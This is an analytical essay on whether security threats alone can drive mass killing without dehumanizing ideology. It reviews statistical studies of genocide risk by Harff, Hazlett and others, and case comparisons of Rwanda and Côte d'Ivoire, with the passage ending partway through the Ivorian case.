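# Whether security logic alone produces mass killing without dehumanizing ideology

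## Two explanations of mass killing and what would tell them apart

Mass killing is a large, coordinated campaign of lethal violence that systematically targets civilians. The term covers genocides and some bombing campaigns, counterinsurgency wars and political purges. Jonathan Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, puts the death toll since the start of the twentieth century at between 80 and 200 million, well above the 34 million soldiers who died in that century's battles. Some scholars argue that leaders choose mass killing when they face a threat and the other ways of dealing with it look worse. Others argue that a threat leads to mass killing only where people already hold certain ideas about the victims, for instance that they do not belong to the nation or are less than human. The two sides disagree about whether security logic, which treats killing only as a means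 of removing a threat, is enough to produce mass killing without such ideas.

The dispute has lasted partly because the usual evidence fits both explanations. Leaders who order exterminations tend to describe their victims as dangerous and also to despise them, so their speeches can support either one. *Why we kill*, The Journalist's Resource's summary of a literature review by the political scientist Benjamin Valentino, reports that before the 1990s many writers attributed such violence to ancient tribal hatreds or to individual madmen. Officials spoke in similar terms. In 1992 Lawrence Eagleburger, then acting US secretary of state, said of the Yugoslav war that "there is no rationality at all about ethnic conflict". Most political scientists now think that powerful people use violence against civilians to get or keep something, but they still disagree about how much that explains.

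### Mass killing, extermination and genocide

Scholars don't agree on how many deaths make a killing "mass". *Final Solutions* (Valentino 2013, first published in 2004) requires 50,000 intentional deaths of noncombatants within five years. Alex Bellamy, who studies the prevention of atrocities, counts campaigns with at least 5,000 civilian deaths. A later statistical study by Jay Ulfelder and Valentino used a lower threshold of 1,000 a year. Leader Maynard mostly uses 10,000 a year, the same average rate as Valentino's, and admits that the line is rather arbitrary.

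The minimum death toll used to define mass killing can affect which explanation fits better. Small-scale killing takes few perpetrators and carries little political risk, and Leader Maynard grants that theories with no place for ideology look more plausible there. A dataset with a low threshold will therefore probably favour the strategic explanation. The choice of cases can also favour it. In a review of *Final Solutions*, Gregory Stanton complains that five of Valentino's eight cases are political killings and only three are genocides in the legal sense, which favours an explanation centred on politics.

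Extermination is mass killing that aims to leave no member of the group alive, whether or not they submit. A government that massacres some villagers to frighten the rest into obedience commits mass killing but not extermination, because it needs the rest alive to obey. *Destruction and Control*, a text on civil wars from the Barcelona research institute IBEI, similarly distinguishes armed groups that intend to govern the people under their control from those that intend to destroy them. It is much easier to see how a threat alone could lead to such a massacre than to extermination, so exterminations are the more interesting cases.

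In law, genocide means acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, so it need not be an extermination. The definition leaves out political parties and social classes; the political scientist Barbara Harff uses the word "politicide" for mass killing on political grounds. The Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass killings, notes that most genocides are also mass killings, but many mass killings are not legally genocides. Under its definition of mass killing, the victims can belong to any group that the perpetrators appear to see as distinct, including a class or the inhabitants of a region.

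### The strategic account

Valentino first set out his theory in a doctoral thesis at MIT, also called *Final solutions* (2001). He argues that the push for mass killing usually comes from a small group of political or military leaders, who often carry it out without the active support of the wider society. They mostly need the public not to interfere. Hatred between groups, discrimination and undemocratic government matter less than people commonly assume, because they are widespread and mass killing is rare.

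On this account, leaders have an objective they regard as vital or face a danger to their power. They may first try concessions, ordinary repression or expulsion. If those fail or look too demanding, mass killing comes to seem the best option left. Stanton reports that Valentino applies this even to the Holocaust and the Armenian and Rwandan genocides, which he regards as last resorts after emigration and deportation had failed to remove the group.

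Valentino's own review of the research, as The Journalist's Resource summarizes it, found that large-scale indiscriminate violence against civilians is generally ineffective, at least in the long run. It often turns people against whoever inflicts it. The strategic theory therefore has to be about what leaders believe will work, and critics challenge it most strongly on that point.

Stanton, following the sociologist Max Weber, argues that people can pursue wholly irrational ends by rational means. The Nazis planned the death camps meticulously, but Jews threatened Germany's survival only in Hitler's fantasies, and Valentino does not really explain why the Nazis wanted a Europe without Jews. Stanton also disputes Valentino's claim that mass killing is a "last resort". He argues that the Ottoman government deported Armenians into the Syrian desert as a way of killing them, and that the Hutu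 extremists of 1994 let no Tutsi leave. This second objection is factual and can be checked case by case, but the objection about ends is more fundamental. If a false belief about a threat is the main cause of a mass killing, strategic calculation explains only the last step, from the belief to the killing, and the belief itself still needs explaining.

The strategic account has a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, leaders use mass killing to pursue their goals or respond to their fears, however strange those are. Hardly anyone disputes that now. In the ambitious version, circumstances make mass killing attractive to leaders whatever their ideology, so almost any ruthless government in the same position would do it. Only the ambitious version conflicts with the ideological account, and it is the one that evidence about particular cases can weaken.

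### The ideological account, old and new

In the older, stronger version of the ideological account, hatred or utopian goals drive the killing. Writing after the Holocaust, Karl Popper, Isaiah Berlin and Hannah Arendt associated the danger of mass killing with totalitarian ideologies such as Nazism and Stalinism, whose followers wanted to remake society and abandoned ordinary morality to do so. Daniel Goldhagen went furthest, arguing that an "eliminationist" antisemitism among ordinary Germans was the necessary and sufficient motive for the Holocaust.

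Research on perpetrators casts doubt on this picture. Leader Maynard reports that few of them were deranged or blind with rage, and that the organizations that recruit killers sometimes go to great lengths to weed out sadists and the uncontrollably hateful. Many perpetrators had adopted their justifications only recently and held them half-heartedly.

Leader Maynard agrees with Valentino that mass killing is a strategic form of violence and that its perpetrators are mostly concerned with security. But he denies that circumstances dictate it, because mass killing is risky and exceptionally brutal, and its results are hard to foresee. For almost any crisis in which one can explain why leaders would rationally kill civilians, one can explain at least as well why they would rationally refrain. Their choice depends on ideas about who is dangerous and what one may do about it. He finds six such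 ideas that recur across cases, including the idea that the victims are guilty of serious crimes. The political scientist Scott Straus emphasizes what he calls founding narratives, the stories that a state's leaders tell about whose nation it is and what it exists for. When such a story leaves a group out, leaders are more likely to see that group as a danger in a crisis.

The newer account uses the word "ideology" too broadly. For Leader Maynard an ideology is any distinctive political worldview, which would include an air force's doctrine about bombing cities. The claim that mass killing requires ideology then comes close to the claim that it requires people with political beliefs. He reasonably replies that hardliners and moderates can face the same crisis and disagree about how to respond, so the content of their beliefs must matter. But the beliefs in question are hardline ideas about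 security, and a person can hold those without thinking anyone subhuman. On whether *dehumanizing* ideology is necessary, Leader Maynard and Valentino disagree less than the labels suggest.

### Threat, exclusion, dehumanization and hatred

Arguments about "ideology" often run together four attitudes that can occur separately.

Perceiving a threat means believing that a group will do harm. The belief may be false and is often secondhand. A village administrator in Myanmar, for example, called Muslims violent but acknowledged that he had never met one. People can perceive a threat without thinking less of the group's members, as when soldiers fire on enemy soldiers whom they consider as human as themselves.

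Exclusion means being outside what Leader Maynard (2014), in *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, calls the "universe of obligations", the set of people to whom perpetrators think they owe anything. A government can shut some of its own citizens out of that set, while citizens of an enemy state may be outside it from the start without anyone having insulted them. An exclusionary ideology goes further, because it is a belief system whose overriding purpose justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people. It is one of the risk factors in Harff's statistical model of genocide.

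Dehumanization means regarding people as less than human. The German general Lothar von Trotha, who commanded the destruction of the Herero in southern Africa, declared that "no war may be conducted humanely against nonhumans".

The feeling of hatred doesn't fit neatly with dehumanization, because people hate those they blame and seldom blame vermin. Leader Maynard treats accusing victims of guilt as a separate route to killing. He also worries that phrases like "hate speech" draw attention away from factual claims, such as the claim that the victims are plotting an attack, which can persuade people who have no strong feelings either way.

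Someone acting on pure security logic would perceive a threat and give no weight to the lives of the people killed. In one sense, this already excludes the victims, because it puts them outside the killer's universe of obligations. It is unclear whether this exclusion requires a doctrine or whether fear, distance or indifference is enough. Most people find killing hard, so something usually has to remove their reluctance.

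### Who decides, who kills, and what "necessary" means

Valentino and Goldhagen disagree partly because they study different people. Valentino asks why leaders adopt a policy of killing, while Goldhagen asks why ordinary Germans carried one out. Leader Maynard distinguishes those who initiate the policy, those who do the killing, and bystanders who could have obstructed it. He expects ideology to motivate the initiators more than the killers, for whom it more often makes killing seem permissible or helps them live with one massacre and go on to the next.

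We can therefore infer little about one group from evidence about another. Many of the men in a shooting unit may have felt no hatred even if their leaders were fanatics, and leaders who reasoned coldly may still have needed propaganda to get the order carried out. Leaders cannot count on obedience. Security or military forces refused to fire on civilians or turned against their rulers in Iran in 1979 and Egypt in 2011.

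A cause is sufficient if the effect always follows from it, and necessary if the effect never occurs without it. Goldhagen claimed that German antisemitism was both for the Holocaust. Leader Maynard claims only that ideology is necessary. In his view, several combinations of causes can lead to mass killing, and all of them include a justifying ideology, which is never sufficient by itself. Threat alone is not sufficient either, since most wars do not involve mass killing, so anyone who defends the ambitious strategic account has to name the further circumstances in which threat leads to it.

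A single clear case of mass killing without dehumanization would be enough to show that dehumanization is not necessary for mass killing. Mass killing without dehumanization could still be rare, and extermination might still require dehumanization.

### Five tests

Five questions help to tell the accounts apart in a particular case. None of them is decisive alone.

1. Does the killing rise and fall with the threat? If leaders kill to remove a danger, the killing should grow when the danger grows and slacken when it passes. Killing that starts without a danger, or speeds up after the danger has gone, counts against the strategic account. A close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leader Maynard also expects ideology to turn murderous in a crisis. The measure of the threat has to come from somewhere other than the perpetrators' speeches, or the test is circular.

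2. Does it stop on surrender? Killing to coerce people has done its job once they give in. Killing that goes on afterwards is extermination, or close to it. The leaders may want the group gone for its own sake, but they may also have decided, quite coldly, that it would rebel again in ten years.

3. Do the killers also kill people who could pose no threat? Infants are the plainest example. Security logic can reach them, but only with an extra premise, such as that the children will grow up to take revenge, and a premise like that is already a theory about what the group is. It matters too whether the killers sought the infants out or dropped bombs on a city knowing that infants lived there.

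4. Does the perpetrator pay a strategic price to go on killing? Someone who kills for safety should stop when the killing makes him less safe. Stalin's purge of the Red Army in the 1930s, for one, left it badly weakened when Germany invaded. Yet leaders misjudge, and a costly killing may only be a mistake. The telling cases are those in which they knew the cost and carried on.

5. Do equally threatened actors without the ideology refrain? This is the only test that looks beyond the case itself, and the literature long neglected it. Political Science Now's *Making and Unmaking Nations*, a review of Straus's book of that name, stresses his complaint that existing theories predict far more genocides than occur and that scholars seldom study the places where one could have happened and did not. Leader Maynard uses the comparison against the strategic reading of the Armenian genocide: other European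 empires had similar worries about their minorities during the First World War and did not annihilate them. The weak point is "equally". No two governments face quite the same threat, and one that held back may have had a wary ally or a shortage of troops to thank for it.

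## Exclusionary ideology in the statistics of genocide

Comparing a hundred or more crises avoids some of this difficulty because it shows which features were more common where the killing happened. Barbara Harff (2003) made such a comparison in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, a study the CIA commissioned in 1998 after President Clinton called for better early warning of genocide. Much of the later statistical work uses her list of cases, her coding of ideology, or both.

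### Harff's model

Harff started with 126 internal wars and regime collapses that the US government's State Failure project had identified as beginning between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government, or a rival authority in a civil war, later committed genocide or politicide. Harff compared these with the other 91, a design that comes from epidemiology, where researchers compare people who fell ill with similar people who did not. She left out peaceful countries because comparing Rwanda with Canada, for example, would mostly show that Canada had no war.

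Her full list has 37 genocides and politicides, and 36 of them began during or just after an upheaval of this kind. The exception, Syria's killing of the Muslim Brotherhood and its supporters in 1981–82, grew out of a rebellion too small for the project's list. Upheaval therefore looks nearly necessary for genocide inside a state, but 91 of the 126 upheavals passed without one. Her data don't cover the bombing of foreign civilians in wars between states.

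For each crisis Harff recorded features of the country, taking the year before the killing began where there was killing. She then used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each feature shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. Six features ended up in the final model:

- a lot of political upheaval in the previous 15 years
- an earlier genocide or politicide since 1955
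- a ruling elite with an exclusionary ideology
- autocratic government
- a ruling elite that represents an ethnic minority
- little foreign trade relative to the size of the economy

Harff estimated an odds ratio of 2.55 for exclusionary ideology, with a p-value of 0.07. If ideology made no difference, chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 7 times in 100, and researchers usually want 5 or fewer. When she varied the other predictors, the odds ratio ranged from 2.26 to 2.55 and the p-value from 0.07 to 0.11, so the evidence was consistent but not strong.

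The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A crisis with a 20% risk of genocide has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.55 raises those odds to about 0.64, which is a risk of 0.64 / 1.64, or about 39%. The risk has not quite doubled, so Harff's description, "two and a half times as likely", overstates the change here. It is about right at low risks. By her estimates, a crisis with none of the six risk factors has a 2.8% chance of genocide, and one with only an exclusionary ideology has a 6.9% chance.

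The risk factors in Harff's model compound. With all six present, the estimated probability of mass killing is 90%. With every factor except exclusionary ideology, it is still 79%, though the margin of error is 43% to 95%. So even in this model, a government without an exclusionary ideology can be very likely to commit mass killing.

The study is best known for its 74% accuracy. Harff counted any crisis with an estimated risk above 25% as an alarm, which caught 26 of the 35 genocides (74%) and correctly raised no alarm for 66 of the other 91 crises (73%). Predicting "no genocide" every time would have been right in 72% of the crises but missed every genocide. About half of Harff's alarms were false. Some of her misses occurred because the model used data from the previous year. Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972 counted as democracies because Pinochet and Marcos had not yet ended democratic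 rule.

### Hazlett's correction

Harff once described her estimates as the chance that a genocide would begin in the following year. In 2011 Chad Hazlett, in *New Lessons Learned*, showed that this description is wrong. Harff's data include each crisis only once, so 28% of the observations end in genocide. But the crises lasted for more than 1,000 country-years in total, and fewer than 3.5% of those years came just before a genocide. Treating her percentages as yearly risks would therefore predict about eight times too many genocides.

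The 79% and 90% above are better read as a ranking of crises from less to more dangerous, because they don't refer to any definite period, including a whole crisis. For crises with a genocide, Harff used data from the year before the killing, and for the others she used a year near the start of the crisis. An analyst watching a new crisis cannot know which year will be the one before a genocide.

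Hazlett corrected the model by taking every country's data from the year before its crisis began, which left 124 crises, 33 of them with a genocide. The evidence for two of the six predictors then weakened sharply, with the p-value rising from 0.09 to 0.47 for an earlier genocide and from 0.09 to 0.41 for a minority elite. Hazlett finds the first change unsurprising, because the records start in 1955 and a country with no recorded genocide may have had no recorded crisis.

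The estimate for ideology became stronger after Hazlett's repairs. The odds ratio rose from Harff's 2.55 to about 3.7, and its natural logarithm, which is the coefficient in logistic regression, rose from 0.94 to 1.32. With the new ratio, the 20% risk in the worked example rises to about 48%.

### Why the effect of ideology grew

Hazlett then built a model around the strategic account, in which regimes use genocide to fend off challengers. It included whether the crisis began with a war, iron and steel production as a rough measure of state strength, and whether the regime was a full autocracy or mixed autocratic and democratic features. A second version added the size of the army and the limits on the executive's power. The coefficient on ideology grew once he measured threat and weakness directly, though it should have shrunk towards zero if ideology had only been standing in for them.

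| Model | Coefficient for ideology | Odds ratio | A 20% risk becomes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harff | 0.94 | 2.55 | 39% | 0.07 |
| Hazlett, timing corrected, two predictors dropped | 1.32 | 3.7 | 48% | 0.015 |
| Hazlett, strategic model 1 | 2.88 | 18 | 82% | 0.001 |
| Hazlett, strategic model 2 | 4.01 | 55 | 93% | 0.001 |

The last two rows can't be taken at face value. A model overfits when it captures accidents of the cases it was fitted to. Hazlett's last model has nine predictors for 33 genocides, or fewer than four genocides per predictor, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. With so little data, a handful of crises can determine a coefficient, and estimates can become enormous if some combination of features separates the genocides from the other crises almost perfectly. The coefficient for autocracy in the same model is 6.62, which would multiply the odds of genocide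 by about 750. That number is not credible, and the 4.01 for ideology comes from the same calculation. Logistic coefficients also tend to grow when a researcher adds other strong predictors, even if the original variable matters no more than before.

Hazlett checked for overfitting. He added 18 more recent crises, for a total of 142, then fitted the model to a random 124 of them and forecast the other 18, repeating this 500 times. On average, the model correctly predicted 76% of the genocides in the held-out crises, down from 91% in the original data but slightly above the 73% for the corrected version of Harff's model. This is decent evidence that the forecasts are useful, but it doesn't show how large the effect of ideology is. Hazlett says that he is forecasting and makes no causal claims.

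His separate model of yearly risk probably gives a better estimate of the effect's size. It covers 1,041 years of crisis, and its coefficient for ideology is 0.96 (p = 0.034), almost the same as Harff's. With the other variables at their averages, an exclusionary ideology raises the chance that a genocide begins in the next year from about 0.8% to 2.1%. From both studies, it seems fair to conclude that an exclusionary ideology multiplies the odds by somewhere between two and four.

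### What counts as an exclusionary ideology

None of this tells us whether governments need to despise their victims, because that isn't what Harff measured. She counted five kinds of regime as exclusionary:

- strict Marxist-Leninist states, such as North Korea
- states that govern by Sharia and leave little room for other religions, such as Saudi Arabia
- regimes with doctrines of ethnic superiority or exclusivity, such as South Africa under apartheid
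- strict secular nationalists who shut religious movements out of politics, as in Turkey
- rigid anticommunists, including Taiwan and South Korea until the 1980s and the "national security" regimes of Latin America in the 1960s and 1970s

The anticommunist regimes make it hard to use the variable to decide between the ideological and strategic accounts. Their security doctrine identified an internal enemy and set out how the state should deal with it, which is close to what the strategic account means by responding to a threat. When such a regime kills, the case counts statistically as evidence for the role of ideology, though a defender of the strategic account could also claim it.

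Argentina's military government of the late 1970s shows how hard it is to separate security logic from ideology. *The Strategic Versus the Neo-Ideological Model*, Liam Palcu-Johnston's 2023 master's thesis at McGill University, draws on research into how the officers used their National Security Doctrine. They concentrated on the parts that favoured violence, though the doctrine also allowed for economic, social and psychological measures against insurgents. They counted social democrats and human rights organizations among the subversives. By 1976 they had almost defeated the guerrillas, but they stepped up the coercion anyway. The killing did not decline with the threat, which counts against a simple strategic reading. But the officers' mistake was about who was dangerous, and they condemned their enemies as morally bankrupt and untrustworthy, which is not the same as dehumanizing them.

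Harff reports one coefficient for all five kinds of regime, so readers can't tell whether the association comes mostly from ethnic supremacists or mostly from anticommunists and Marxists.

There is also some risk of circularity. Harff requires evidence that the authorities intended to destroy a group, and one sign she looks for is hate propaganda by elites. Such propaganda presumably also makes a coder more likely to call a regime's ideology exclusionary, so some of the same evidence may count toward both the cause and the effect. Harff assigned the ideology codes herself. A second team repeated the coding independently, which guards against slips, but its members, like Harff, could know which regimes had gone on to kill.

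### Mostly political killings

Most of the cases don't resemble the Holocaust. Harff classifies 25 of the 37 as politicides, although in 13 of those the victims also belonged to a particular ethnic or religious community. Another seven combine politicide and genocide, and only five are genocides alone: Burma in 1978, Bosnia, Rwanda in 1994, and Burundi in 1988 and 1993. She sets no minimum death toll, and Iran's killing of about 900 Baha'is meets her definition of genocide. Such cases should favour the strategic account, yet ideology still has some predictive power in this dataset.

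Harff thought there were two kinds of case. In what she calls ideological genocides, a new elite comes to power with a vision of a purified society, as in Iran after its revolution. In retributive ones, a government fighting a civil war tries to destroy its opponents' base of support. Her examples of the retributive kind include South Vietnam, East Timor, Guatemala and Sri Lanka.

Sri Lanka is probably the clearest case for the strategic account in her article. By the middle of 1989 the JVP, a Marxist movement among the country's Sinhalese majority, was close to a military victory and had refused to negotiate. The government, also dominated by Sinhalese, gave the army a free hand in July. Death squads killed young Sinhalese in the poor rural areas where most JVP supporters lived, and between 13,000 and 30,000 people died. By January 1990 the JVP's leadership was gone and its supporters were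 too frightened to act, and the killings stopped. The killing rose and fell with the threat, and the perpetrators and victims came from the same ethnic group. Harff's model, which gives a democracy like Sri Lanka a low risk, missed this case.

A regression that pools both kinds of case estimates an average, so the odds ratio could be about 2.5 even if ideology were essential in one kind and irrelevant in the other.

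### Genocide without exclusionary ideology

Looking for combinations of conditions is one way to avoid the averaging. Timothy Williams (2016), in *More Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, applied qualitative comparative analysis to 139 crises, 40 of them with a genocide or politicide. This method treats each condition as present or absent and searches for combinations that are consistently followed by genocide. Williams found two, both of which include an autocratic regime and a ruling elite whose ethnicity is a political issue. One also includes an exclusionary ideology, and the other includes severe political upheaval instead.

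*Why Genocide Occurs*, a version of the paper, gives the underlying counts. Regimes with an exclusionary ideology were responsible for 25 of the 40 genocides and held power in 22 of the 99 crises that did not lead to genocide. Genocide therefore followed 53% of the crises with an exclusionary ideology and 16% of those without, a big difference. But 15 genocides happened without the ideology, so if the coding is right, an exclusionary ideology in Harff's sense is not necessary for genocide or politicide.

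The 15 cases don't show that dehumanization is unnecessary, because Harff's categories describe a regime's official doctrine, and a government without one can still broadcast that its enemies are vermin. Williams's combinations also need some caution, because six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations, many of which can contain only a few of the 139 crises.

Saucier and Akers (2018), in *Democidal Thinking*, came closer to measuring what perpetrators thought. They analysed the rhetoric that mobilized support for killing in 20 democides (killing programmes associated with governments) and found 20 attitudes that were present in most of them. The list is useful for recognizing the mindset, but it cannot establish that the attitudes lead to killing. It draws only on cases where killing occurred, and threatened leaders who never killed anyone may talk in much the same way.

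### Revolutionary leaders

*Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Nam Kyu Kim, 2016) compares leaders in 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. Leaders who had come to power through a revolution and transformed their societies governed in 13% of the country-years but began 18 of the 41 genocides and politicides. After controlling for civil war, foreign war, political instability and other factors, Kim estimated their yearly risk of starting one at 1.3%, against 0.3% for other leaders. Leaders who had seized power irregularly without a revolution, for instance in a coup, were not clearly more likely to start one than those who took office by normal means.

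He then split the revolutionaries by ideology, using Harff's categories. For those with an exclusionary ideology, the coefficient was 2.01, an odds ratio of about 7.5 compared with leaders who took office normally. For those without one, it was 0.61, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.026), although it is based on only 32 genocides with complete data.

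Two of Kim's other results are hard to explain under the ambitious strategic account, in which circumstances matter and the leader's ideas do not. The raised risk did not end with the turmoil just after the revolution, and it reappeared when leaders had been in power for a decade or more. He also did not find that it depended on the country being at war. However, revolutionaries also tend to tolerate risk, to have used violence successfully before and to command loyal organizations, and Kim says he cannot tell how much each contributes to the effect.

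### Does ideology make threats more dangerous?

The newer ideological account, in which ideology shapes how leaders interpret threats, predicts more specifically that a civil war or an assassination should raise the risk of mass killing more where leaders already hold exclusionary beliefs. In his thesis, Palcu-Johnston tested this on 158 countries between 1955 and 2011. He used an updated version of Harff's ideology variable but took his data on mass killings from a different dataset, which counts campaigns that killed at least 1,000 civilians from a targeted group.

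Palcu-Johnston found that exclusionary ideology roughly doubled the odds that a mass killing would begin the next year (coefficient 0.694, p < 0.05), and that a civil war roughly tripled them. He then added interaction terms to test whether threats affected regimes with the ideology differently from regimes without it. He tried six kinds of threat, including guerrilla wars and coups, and none of the terms was statistically significant. He had expected significant interactions and concluded that his theory had failed.

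This seems too harsh. Mass killings begin in fewer than 1% of country-years, so the interaction estimates are very imprecise. For civil war, ideology could plausibly cut the effect on the odds to about a quarter of its size, triple it, or do anything in between. Ideology could also change the effect on the risk itself without changing the effect on the odds. In his predicted probabilities, civil war raises the risk by four percentage points (from 1% to 5%) for regimes without the ideology and by six (from 3% to 9%) for regimes with it. The thesis is weak evidence against the idea that ideology shapes how regimes see threats, and better evidence that ideology and threat both matter.

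Threat can also help produce the ideology. In *State Context and Exclusionary Ideologies*, the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm examined where such ideologies appeared in 159 countries between 1955 and 2009. They tended to emerge around independence and irregular regime changes, and threats to political elites also played a part. This complicates every regression above, because if a frightened government adopts an exclusionary doctrine and then kills, a model that holds ideology constant will attribute some of the fear's effect to the doctrine. A strategic theorist could say that the doctrine is just an expression of the fear, and an ideological theorist could answer that many frightened governments never adopt one. Country-level data on a few dozen genocides probably can't settle this disagreement.

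### What sets off the killing

The evidence on timing favours the strategic account more clearly. In *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing*, Chesler and Verdeja (2025) used data on all countries from 1989 to 2017 to study which events tend to come shortly before governments begin mass killings. Of seven possible triggers, the strongest and most consistent were heavy government losses on the battlefield and successful coups. Rebel killings of civilians generally did not trigger mass killing by the state, nor did most protests or conflict spilling over from elsewhere. If governments mainly killed out of hatred or revenge, one would expect rebel atrocities to be a powerful trigger.

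Battlefield defeats and coups are much more common than mass killings, however. Chesler and Verdeja found that these triggers led to mass killing mainly in autocracies with weak rule of law and unstable politics.

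## Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire: similar wars, different national stories

Scott Straus studied countries where genocide seemed likely but did not happen, to find out why some threatened governments hold back. In his article *Retreating from the Brink* (2012), he argued that scholars had no strong theory of why countries with a similar risk of genocide have such different outcomes. They had mostly studied what drives leaders to escalate and paid little attention to what restrains them.

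For his main comparison, in *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Straus surveyed large-scale violence in sub-Saharan Africa since 1960 and then studied five countries closely. In each, the government fought rebels who came mainly from a particular region or ethnic group. The governments of Rwanda and Sudan committed genocide, while those of Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal did not, though the usual theories would have predicted it. Turner (2018), in *Scott Straus, Making and Unmaking Nations*, thinks comparing modern African states makes his claims more modest and more convincing than the usual comparisons among the Holocaust, Cambodia and other famous genocides.

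### Founding narratives and how Straus measured them

When a rebellion starts, leaders have to decide who the enemy is. Straus argues that a founding narrative that reserves the nation for one group makes it easy to treat everyone in the group the rebels come from as part of the attack. Leaders who describe the nation as a union of many peoples have more reason to distinguish the rebels from the rest of their group, and to negotiate.

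In Straus's theory, ideas lead to genocide only when the circumstances of a war drive escalation, as Paul Staniland stresses in a review for *Perspectives on Politics* that Political Science Now excerpted. *Killing Campaigns*, a summary Straus wrote for the foundation that funded the early stages of his research, also lists restraints that have little to do with ideas, such as an economy that violence would damage. Leaders also need agreement within the elite, help from local officials and a public that complies.

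To measure the narratives, Straus built a database of presidential speeches from 1960 to 2005 and looked at how presidents described the nation. This avoids some of the circularity in Harff's data, because a president speaking in 1970 could not know what his successors would do in 1994, although Straus knew the outcome when he read the speeches.

### Rwanda, 1990–1994

Tutsi made up roughly a tenth of Rwanda's population, and Belgium, the colonial power, ruled largely through Tutsi chiefs. Between 1959 and 1961 Hutu politicians overthrew the Tutsi monarchy, and many thousands of Tutsi fled abroad. The Hutu presidents who followed treated this "Hutu revolution" as the birth of the nation. In their account, the majority had freed itself from feudal masters and now rightly held power. When armed exiles raided the country in December 1963, officials and local Hutu killed thousands of Tutsi living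 in Rwanda who had taken no part in the raid.

On 1 October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), an army made up mostly of Tutsi exiles and their children, invaded from Uganda. The government arrested thousands of people, most of them Tutsi, and local officials organized massacres within two weeks. In December 1991 a commission of army officers defined the main enemy as Tutsi inside or outside the country who were extremist and nostalgic for power and had never accepted the revolution of 1959. This definition illustrates Straus's argument well. The officers were writing about a real military threat, but they described it using the founding narrative, in terms that could cover people who had never fought.

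The war also weakened the regime. President Juvénal Habyarimana had to accept opposition parties, and in August 1993 he signed a peace agreement that gave the RPF half of the army's officer posts. Two months later, Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi murdered the country's first elected Hutu president, which helped Hutu hardliners in Rwanda argue that sharing power with Tutsi was suicidal. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down Habyarimana's plane. Within a day, soldiers had killed the prime minister and other moderate Hutu politicians, hardliners had taken over the government, and the RPF had resumed its offensive. In about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and civilians killed between 500,000 and 800,000 Tutsi, most of the Tutsi in the country. They also killed thousands of Hutu. The killing ended when the RPF won the war in July.

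The timing of the killing in Rwanda fits the strategic account fairly well at the national level, since massacres followed the invasion and the genocide began when the war restarted. It fits less well locally. In Butare, a southern province far from the RPF's lines, the Tutsi prefect held off the killing for almost two weeks. Mass killing began there after the government dismissed him, although the military threat to Butare had not changed much.

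The surrender test counts clearly against a strategy of coercion, because the killers attacked Tutsi who had gathered unarmed in churches and schools and had nothing left to concede. They also killed infants, which some organizers justified by saying that the RPF's soldiers had left Rwanda as children. The RPF's commander, Paul Kagame, was a small child when his family fled. Security logic extends to infants only with the added premise that any Tutsi child is a future soldier. The war with the RPF did not show that, and most Tutsi in Rwanda had never joined the RPF.

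It is harder to tell whether the leaders knowingly weakened their own war effort. The genocide discredited the government, and the UN imposed an arms embargo in May 1994, while the army was losing. But civilians with machetes and clubs did much of the killing, so it may have done little to weaken the army at the front. Hardliners also expected to lose their positions under the peace agreement, which helps explain why they would take such a risk.

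### What the killers told Straus

In an earlier book, *The Order of Genocide* (2006), Straus studied why so many ordinary Rwandans took part. He interviewed 210 men in 15 prisons. He chose prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced, partly because they had less to gain from lying, and selected them at random where he could.

The men who took part had been farmers, teachers, fishermen and carpenters, and as a group they resembled Rwanda's adult male population. Straus told UW–Madison, his university, that he had expected monsters. Shaw's *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide* (2007) adds that most of the men were in their thirties, which he attributes to the organizers' household-by-household recruitment. Straus estimates that only 14–17% of Hutu men took part, but Shaw calls Rwanda's the most participatory of the major genocides.

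Most of the men said they had joined in mainly because they feared what other Hutu would do to them if they refused. Local instigators put more weight on the RPF and the president's assassination. Few described an old hatred, and most said they had got on well with their Tutsi neighbours before the war. Many had Tutsi relatives. Straus concluded that ethnicity mattered mainly because the war and the assassination led people to treat all Tutsi as one enemy. He gave less weight to any settled belief that Tutsi were subhuman.

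Convicted killers have good reason to say that others forced them, because it makes them less guilty. Many of the former perpetrators Caspar interviewed in Rwanda and Cambodia also said they had simply followed orders, and some mentioned coercion, fear for their own lives and hateful propaganda. They had the same motive to excuse themselves, so her interviews don't remove the doubt. But Straus also compared five communities. Genocide did not take place in Giti, in the north, where the local mayor opposed the violence and the RPF arrived before hardliners could get rid of him. If hatred among ordinary people had been the main cause, a mayor's attitude should have mattered much less.

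The interviews are good evidence that most killers did not need to hate Tutsi. They provide much less evidence about the people who gave the orders, who are the main subject of Straus's theory of founding narratives. Intimidation can explain why a reluctant man joined in, but only if other Hutu were already committed enough to threaten him.

### Côte d'Ivoire, 2002–2011

Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president of Côte d'Ivoire from independence in 1960 until his death in 1993, described his country as a home for many peoples and recommended settling disputes through dialogue. He welcomed migrants from Burkina Faso and Mali, who grew much of the cocoa the country depended on. He was no democrat, and in 1970 his troops crushed a revolt near the town of Gagnoa, where the death toll is still disputed. But in Straus's reading, he left his successors a plural idea of the nation.

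His successor, Henri Konan Bédié, promoted *ivoirité*, or "Ivorianness", which divided supposedly genuine Ivorians from immigrants and, in practice, from many northerners. In 2000 the supreme court barred Alassane Ouattara, a former prime minister from the north, from running for president because of doubts about his nationality. After the election, gendarmes murdered dozens of northerners in Abidjan, the largest city.

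In September 2002 northern soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire rebelled. They failed to capture Abidjan but soon held the northern half of the country. Supporters of President Laurent Gbagbo formed militias and a youth movement called the Young Patriots, who harassed northerners and foreigners at roadblocks. Pro-government newspapers spread hostile stories about both groups. In March 2004 security forces and militias killed at least 120 people while suppressing an opposition march. Some observers warned of another Rwanda.

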